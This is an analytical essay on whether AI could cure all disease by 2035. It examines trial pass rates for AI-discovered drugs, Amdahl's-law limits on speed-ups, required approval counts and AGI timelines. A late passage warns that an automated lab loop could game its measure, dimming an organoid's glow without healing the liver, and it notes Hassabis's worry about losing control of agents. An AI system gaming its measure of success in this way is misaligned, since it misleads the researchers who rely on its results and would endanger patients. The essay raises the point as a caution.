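The Phase 1 rate is much higher than the 47 percent that Norstella found for all drugs. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate a molecule, so the higher rate fits the idea that AI is good at designing molecules with the right properties. The Phase 2 rate is also above Norstella's 28 percent, but ten drugs are far too few to establish a difference. Ten ordinary drugs, each with a 28 percent chance of success, would produce four or more successes about 30 percent of the time.

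Even the Phase 1 result has weaknesses. A drug usually counts as passing when its developer takes it into the next phase, and a young company with one or two drugs has strong reasons to continue. The analysis also mixes different uses of AI, including finding new molecules, new targets and new uses for existing drugs. An existing drug with a known safety record should pass Phase 1 easily, however its developers chose it. The analysis had no comparison group of similar drugs that similar companies had developed without AI.

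Suppose the Phase 1 advantage is real and everything else stays the same. Using Norstella's figures for the other stages, 12.4 of every 100 drugs that enter trials would win approval instead of 6.7:

0.875 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 0.124

The result is close to the 12 percent that Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, hopes AI can achieve, although he starts from 8 percent. Going from 6.7 to 12.4 percent would nearly double the number of new medicines from the same number of trials, which would greatly benefit patients. But the large majority of drugs would still fail, mostly because they didn't help patients enough. If the 40 percent rate in Phase 2 also held, about 18 of every 100 would be approved.

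### What trials could show before 2035

Phase 2 results should come early enough to test the loosest reading of Hassabis's forecast, that researchers will have a dependable way to find cures. Drugs that enter their first trials around the end of 2026 should mostly have Phase 2 results by about 2031. If AI raised the Phase 2 pass rate from 28 to 60 percent, about 20 completed trials would probably be enough to show it. An increase to 40 percent would take more than 100 trials to detect reliably. Researchers would also have to agree beforehand on which drugs count as AI-designed, which could be hard, as the case of zasocitinib shows.

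The results of Isomorphic's first ten or so drugs will be far more informative than the result of its first alone. With a Phase 2 pass rate of 28 percent, the first drug would probably fail, and even with a rate of 60 percent it would fail two times in five. A success could come from luck or from choosing a well-understood target. The company would have to start many of these drugs soon for the results to arrive by 2035.

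The stricter readings of the forecast already look doubtful because they require so many new medicines. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024. If it approved twice as many every year from 2027 to 2034, it would approve 800 by the deadline. There are about 7,000 known rare diseases, most with no approved treatment, as well as common diseases that current drugs control but don't cure. Some drugs work for several diseases, but 800 would still leave most of these patients without a cure. Nothing in the trial record so far suggests that AI will do much more than double or triple approvals.

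## Does the disease forecast require AI that works without supervision?

In the *60 Minutes* interview, Hassabis said that maybe one day people can "cure all disease with the help of AI", a passage that Dattani and Trefethen quote on their medical podcast, *Hard Drugs*. Help could mean software that designs molecules faster, or a system that runs the research by itself. The forecast therefore has at least three readings:

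- Supervised tools are enough, because they make human experts far faster.
- The forecast relies on AGI, which would arrive around 2030 and take over steps that people do now.
- The forecast goes beyond what either kind of AI could deliver in a decade.

Most of Hassabis's own remarks suggest that he means supervised tools. In *Daedalus* he expected human experts to supply the hypotheses for roughly the period his disease forecast covers. The Argument, an online magazine, also takes him to mean tools that speed up protein prediction and drug discovery and so gradually lead to treatments.

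His older plans depend more on AGI. When he pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010, the plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He said in the Stanford talk that he specifically had science and medicine in mind for the second step, according to McDowell's transcript. The founders expected the first step to take around 20 years, and he thinks they are "pretty much on track", according to a transcript on the website Versolexis.

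Isomorphic Labs' *The Quest to 'Solve All Disease' with AI* (2025) connects the company's mission to general models and to agents that learn to search. But in the company's published example, people choose the target and the agents search for molecules that act on it, which is far from AGI.

### How much time faster tools could save

If only part of a process gets faster, the rest limits the gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and write it as

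S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes.

Suppose a drug program takes ten years, four of them for discovery, and AI makes discovery ten times faster. Then p is 0.4 and s is 10, so S = 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56. The program still takes 6.4 years. If discovery took no time, the program would take six years.

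With the real figures, there is even less to gain. In January 2024 Hassabis said he wanted to cut the stage before clinical trials from an average of five years to two, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind Spin-off Aims To Halve Drug Discovery Times Following Big Pharma Deals*. Clinical development took ten years in 2025, so a whole program takes about 15 years and p is one third. The table applies the speed-ups he has mentioned at various times.

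| Speed-up before trials | Where the figure comes from | Time before trials | Whole program | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | His 2024 aim of two years instead of five | 2 years | 12 years | 1.25 |
| 10 times | His lower estimate in *Daedalus* of how much more efficient experts could become | 6 months | 10.5 years | 1.43 |
| 100 times | His higher estimate in *Daedalus* | 18 days | 10.05 years | 1.49 |
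| 1,000 times | His hope for moving drug discovery into computer simulation, in an article by Fortune (2026) | 2 days | 10.005 years | 1.50 |

The overall gain can't exceed 1.5 times, however good the tools become. Going from a hundredfold to a thousandfold speed-up would save another 16 days. The more modest aim from 2024 would already save three of the five years available.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Fiona Marshall of the drug maker Novartis thinks AI could cut five years from drug discovery, but that nobody can bypass safety trials in people.

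The calculation does not rule out meeting the deadline for a single disease. A project that started in late 2026 and reached its first trial six months later would have nearly eight years for its trials before April 2035. That is only about a fifth less than the recent average, and osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, took less than three years. The formula covers one program at a time, so it leaves out the benefit of running many more at once. Whether enough of them could succeed depends on how many diseases need a drug.

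### How many new medicines a decade would need

There is no agreed count of diseases without a cure, partly because doctors can divide diseases in different ways. Cancer alone covers more than 200 diseases, according to Transformer, a publication about AI. Most of the roughly 7,000 known rare diseases have no approved treatment, which gives a rough minimum of 3,500.

To approve 3,500 drugs in the eight years from 2027 to 2034, the FDA would have to approve about 440 a year, nearly nine times the 50 it approved in 2024. If approvals stayed at 50 a year, each new drug would have to cure almost nine of these diseases, and companies would have to stop developing drugs for anything else.

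One drug can work for several diseases, so fewer drugs would be needed. If each drug treated three, 146 approvals a year would be enough, about three times the present number. But companies would still have to show that the drug worked for each disease, and patients are scarce. Dattani says that about 5 percent of people have a rare disease. In a country of 340 million, that is an average of roughly 2,400 patients for each of the 7,000 diseases, fewer than the largest Phase 3 trials enroll. Regulators accept smaller trials for rare diseases, but researchers still have to find the patients.

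All of these figures count any approved treatment as success. Trikafta would count, although cystic fibrosis patients have to keep taking it. The figures also leave out common diseases such as Alzheimer's.

AI could design better candidates, so that fewer fail. Hassabis told Endpoints News that he hoped for a higher success rate in the stage after discovery, along with a tenfold cut in time and cost (Endpoints News' *Demis Hassabis, DeepMind CEO*). If all new drugs passed Phase 1 at the 88 percent rate of the early AI-discovered drugs, and 60 percent passed Phase 2 instead of 28 percent, about 27 of every 100 drugs entering trials would win approval, based on Norstella's figures for the later stages. That is four times as many as now. If the number of trials stayed the same, the FDA would approve 200 drugs a year, or 1,600 by the end of 2034. Patients would benefit greatly, but 1,600 drugs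 would cover fewer than half of the 3,500.

It is uncertain whether better design would improve Phase 2 that much. Dubach calls it "plausible but unproven" that understanding protein structures better will help predict which drugs work.

Co-Scientist suggested binimetinib, a melanoma drug, for leukemia, and it inhibited three of four leukemia cell lines at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. But Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that in an earlier Phase 2 trial, the drug alone did little for patients who had a particular mutation and whose leukemia had resisted other treatments. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. That might work, but finding out would require another trial.

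### What AGI could change before 2035

Faster tools don't solve the problem of badly chosen drug targets, but AGI might, because it would be able to judge which questions and targets are worth pursuing. This would help most in Phase 2 trials.

Trefethen describes the optimistic view he often hears from friends in San Francisco. Instead of hundreds of thousands of scientists, there might be hundreds of millions of AI agents. People would ask them for the smallest set of experiments that would reveal how to prevent illness, then run those experiments. Angelo (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects something similar and calls it the "compressed 21st century".

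The dates are tight even if this view is right. Hassabis's October forecast puts AGI between late 2028 and late 2029, roughly five and a half to six and a half years before April 2035. Even if AGI found every target and designed every molecule immediately, trials of thousands of drugs would have to start right away and run nearly twice as fast as trials did in 2025.

Amodei has speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, disputes this in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, arguing that the biggest barriers to progress today are rarely a lack of intelligence. Companies still have to recruit patients, follow them and satisfy regulators. She told Transformer that making a drug more likely to work doesn't speed up proving that it does.

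That goes slightly too far. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. At the same rate of recruitment, enrollment would take about four months instead of 16. Osimertinib's quick approval also suggests that a very effective drug can be approved faster.

Teslo is right about trials that have to measure slow outcomes. If success means patients stay free of cancer for five years, the last patient would have to start treatment by April 2030 for the trial to finish by the deadline. On Hassabis's latest dates, AGI would arrive between four months and a year and a half before then.

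Researchers could shorten the wait by measuring a biomarker, a sign in the body that predicts how the patient will do. Teslo and Amodei both want better biomarkers. Transformer points out a circular problem, because AI could help validate biomarkers but would need data from human trials, which run at today's speed.

### The data that nobody has collected

AGI would also need facts about disease that nobody has recorded. AlphaFold had the Protein Data Bank, with 150,000 structures in a standard format, but cancer has no equivalent. Researchers can't follow a single tumor cell as it becomes resistant to a drug, because measuring what is in the cell kills it. Martin Borch Jensen, chief scientific officer of Gordian Biotechnology, told Transformer that AI will hit a bottleneck on questions that need data "that we can't scale".

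Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, notes that no practical number of laboratories can make monkeys age faster. He also doubts that robots can soon take over much of the bench work, since they struggle with tasks that need many small decisions and a delicate touch. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe writes that companies have a lot of old data but may never be able to clean and sort it.

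These objections are strong for diseases of aging but weaker for some others, because researchers can find drugs without understanding the disease. Dattani describes how Tu Youyou, looking for a malaria drug in the 1960s and 1970s, went through more than 2,000 recipes from traditional Chinese medicine, narrowed them to a few hundred and tested several dozen. One of them led to artemisinin, without anyone needing to know how the drug worked.

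Trefethen sees no reason why a language model that had read the old texts could not have suggested good ideas to test. He is especially hopeful about new uses for existing drugs, because manufacturers already know how to make many of them cheaply. Co-Scientist already does this kind of work under supervision, so the approach doesn't require AGI. It works only if the records contain the clue, however, and Dattani notes that rare and neglected diseases often have little data for AI to learn from, even though many have a single cause and could be easier to treat once researchers had studied them.

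Another of her examples shows how long the other steps can take. In the 1990s, researchers testing a drug called xanomeline for Alzheimer's disease noticed that it reduced hallucinations. It also caused vomiting and stomach pain, so they shelved it. Others later combined it with a second drug that blocks its effects outside the brain, and the combination was approved for schizophrenia in 2024. A good AI system might have suggested that combination years earlier, but the trials would still have been necessary.

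The table sets out which limits a more autonomous system could ease.

| Work | What autonomy could ease | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions and targets | Reading all the evidence and pursuing neglected diseases | Missing data about how diseases develop in people |
| Designing molecules | Almost all of the search | Laboratory checks |
| Laboratory experiments | Planning, and routine work that robots can do | Delicate handling, and the time that cells and animals need to grow |
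| Clinical trials | Matching patients to drugs, paperwork and analysis | Recruiting patients and waiting for results |
| Manufacturing | Planning and design | Building factories, and making antibodies or cell therapies reliably |
| Access | Cheaper discovery, which could free money for poorer countries | Paying for the drug and having clinics to give it |

Hassabis told the Stanford audience that if Isomorphic could cut the cost of a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions, or even single millions, it could find cures for neglected diseases without needing a return. Those figures can hardly include clinical trials. If the whole budget were $30 million, a Phase 3 trial with 3,000 people could spend at most $10,000 per patient, and that would leave nothing for discovery, earlier trials or the drugs that fail. His plan could make discovery cheap for the poorest countries, but someone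 else would have to pay for most of the rest.

### How Hassabis answers the objection about trials

Hassabis takes trials into account. In 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), an April podcast interview, he said Isomorphic would first finish its drug design engine, which he expected to take five to ten years. Then, once maybe a dozen AI-designed drugs had gone through the whole process, regulators could check how well the models had predicted the results. If the predictions proved reliable, regulators might drop some steps, such as animal tests, and let companies find the right dose faster, Hvylya reported. He also expects AI to simulate parts of human metabolism and match patients to drugs by their genes.

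This is a sensible way to earn regulators' trust, but it would mostly take effect after his deadline. The design engine would be ready between 2031 and 2036. A dozen approvals would require roughly 80 to 180 drugs to enter trials, because between one in fifteen and one in seven succeed. Drugs from other companies could count toward the dozen, which might bring the date forward. Even so, most drugs entering trials now will finish them around 2036, and regulators would relax the rules only after that.

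The time saved would also be limited. All preclinical work takes roughly a year, so dropping animal tests would save less than that. FDA review takes about ten months. Most of the time goes into the trials, which regulators could shorten now without waiting for proof that AI works. Teslo argues for more and faster early trials in people, which would show sooner whether a target matters.

Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, has also called for companies to rethink trials with regulators, using AI predictions of how a molecule behaves and whether it is toxic (Sequoia Capital's *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*). Most Phase 2 failures concern the disease rather than the molecule, so anticipating them would require a different kind of prediction.

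The simulated cell that Hassabis and Manyika discussed might eventually show what blocking a protein does to the rest of the cell. But even a simulated yeast cell is still some way off, and a human patient is far more complicated.

As a reason for caution about the pace, Dattani quotes the biologist Claus Wilke, who recalls papers from the 2000s that gave the impression researchers had solved several problems in protein design. Twenty years later, all of them are still active areas of research.

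Eric Kelsic, who runs the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer but will "absolutely" be a critical part of how people cure all disease. Most critics in drug discovery would probably accept a version of this. They mainly dispute the forecast date and the suggestion that intelligence is what medicine lacks.

Neither supervised tools nor AGI could plausibly deliver the forecast cures for all disease by 2035. AGI matters for a looser version of the forecast, in which researchers have a dependable way to find cures. Supervised tools might achieve that for diseases with a known cause and plenty of data. For Alzheimer's and most cancers, someone has to work out what a treatment should target, and AGI could help a great deal with that if it had the data.

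### Supervision as a choice and as a limit

Google DeepMind has presented keeping people involved both as a goal and as a response to what current AI can do. Gottweis and colleagues built Co-Scientist for scientists to work with, and they want AI to augment human reasoning and creativity, not replace them. They also write that the design reflects what the underlying language models can currently do. They warn that the system may repeat errors from unreliable papers and that careless use could flood science with poor work.

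Some of the supervision is therefore optional. Co-Scientist produced its second list of leukemia drugs without expert input, and the AI co-mathematician solved nearly half of a set of very hard problems by itself. In both cases, people had already written a precise question, but Hassabis thinks current systems cannot replace scientists in choosing the question.

*Eye on AI* (2026), from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports that several groups are testing agents as autonomous companions to cancer researchers, and describes these agents as still at an early stage. If they improve, laboratories will have to decide how much supervision to keep even when the agents could work without it.

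At Stanford, Hassabis recommended building the first AGI systems as intelligent tools and putting off any decision about systems that seem conscious until scientists understand consciousness better. According to the French technology site Clubic, he expects agents that carry out whole tasks autonomously within two to four years, and he worries about losing control of them. By his account, then, a system able to choose its own research might still work under human direction. For the disease forecast, it would be enough if such a system told people which targets to pursue.

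### A slower route to AGI, or laboratories that run themselves

Hassabis also told the Stanford audience that, if he could have waved a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the best scientists could criticize each other's ideas and test each step. He said AGI would have arrived later, perhaps by ten years, but in the meantime researchers would have used parts of the technology for specialized systems, "like more AlphaFolds", to cure diseases.

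He had made a similar point to the interviewer Cleo Abram in April 2026, saying that with more time in the laboratory, AI might have "maybe cured cancer or something like that", Clubic reported. In his view, chatbots turned AI into a commercial race and drew effort away from science.

These remarks are the clearest sign that he doesn't think curing disease has to wait for AGI, but they are weak evidence that specialized systems would be enough. AlphaFold needed decades of measurements, a clear objective and a blind test, and few problems in medicine have all three. Hassabis has said that drug discovery alone would need half a dozen more breakthroughs as large as AlphaFold.

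His preference matters because a delay could mean more deaths. More than 188,000 people die of cancer every week. Waiting ten more years for AGI would do patients little harm if specialized systems can do the job, but if finding the right targets takes AGI, many people who might have lived would die during the wait.

Emma Pierson, a professor of AI at Berkeley, carries a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. She writes that she would still wait a little longer for a cure if waiting let people approach the new technology more carefully. Emilia Javorsky, who lost a parent to cancer, criticizes the promise that superintelligence will cure it, but believes AI could revolutionize medicine if people build it the right way (Center for Humane Technology).

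In the Co-Scientist paper, which Hassabis co-authored, Gottweis and colleagues hope that "in the fullness of time" they can make the system more autonomous by connecting it to automated laboratories. It would then propose a hypothesis, run the experiment, learn from the result and propose another in a closed loop, with no person having to act between rounds. King's robot Adam did this with yeast genes in the 2000s, so the idea is sound for narrow problems.

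A closed loop would fix a weakness in Co-Scientist, which learns mostly from open-access papers and so misses much of the work behind paywalls and most failed experiments. A laboratory that ran its own tests would record the failed ones too. In the liver fibrosis work, for example, it could have tested more of Co-Scientist's targets than the three that experts selected, including some that the system ranked low.

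A loop that scores drugs by how little an organoid glows could find ways to reduce the glow without healing a liver, which is the same kind of risk that AlphaEvolve's users met. In mathematics, a user can often spot such a trick by looking at a picture, but in biology it might take a failed Phase 2 trial to reveal it. People would therefore have to check the measure regularly against results from patients, even if they approved none of the individual experiments.

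Hassabis's two hopes are more compatible than they first appear. Specialized systems lack data, and automated laboratories could produce a great deal of it, at least on cells and tissues. That could bring large gains without AGI, with people still choosing the diseases and the measures of success. It would help least with diseases that take decades to develop in a living person, for which a 2035 date is also hardest to defend.
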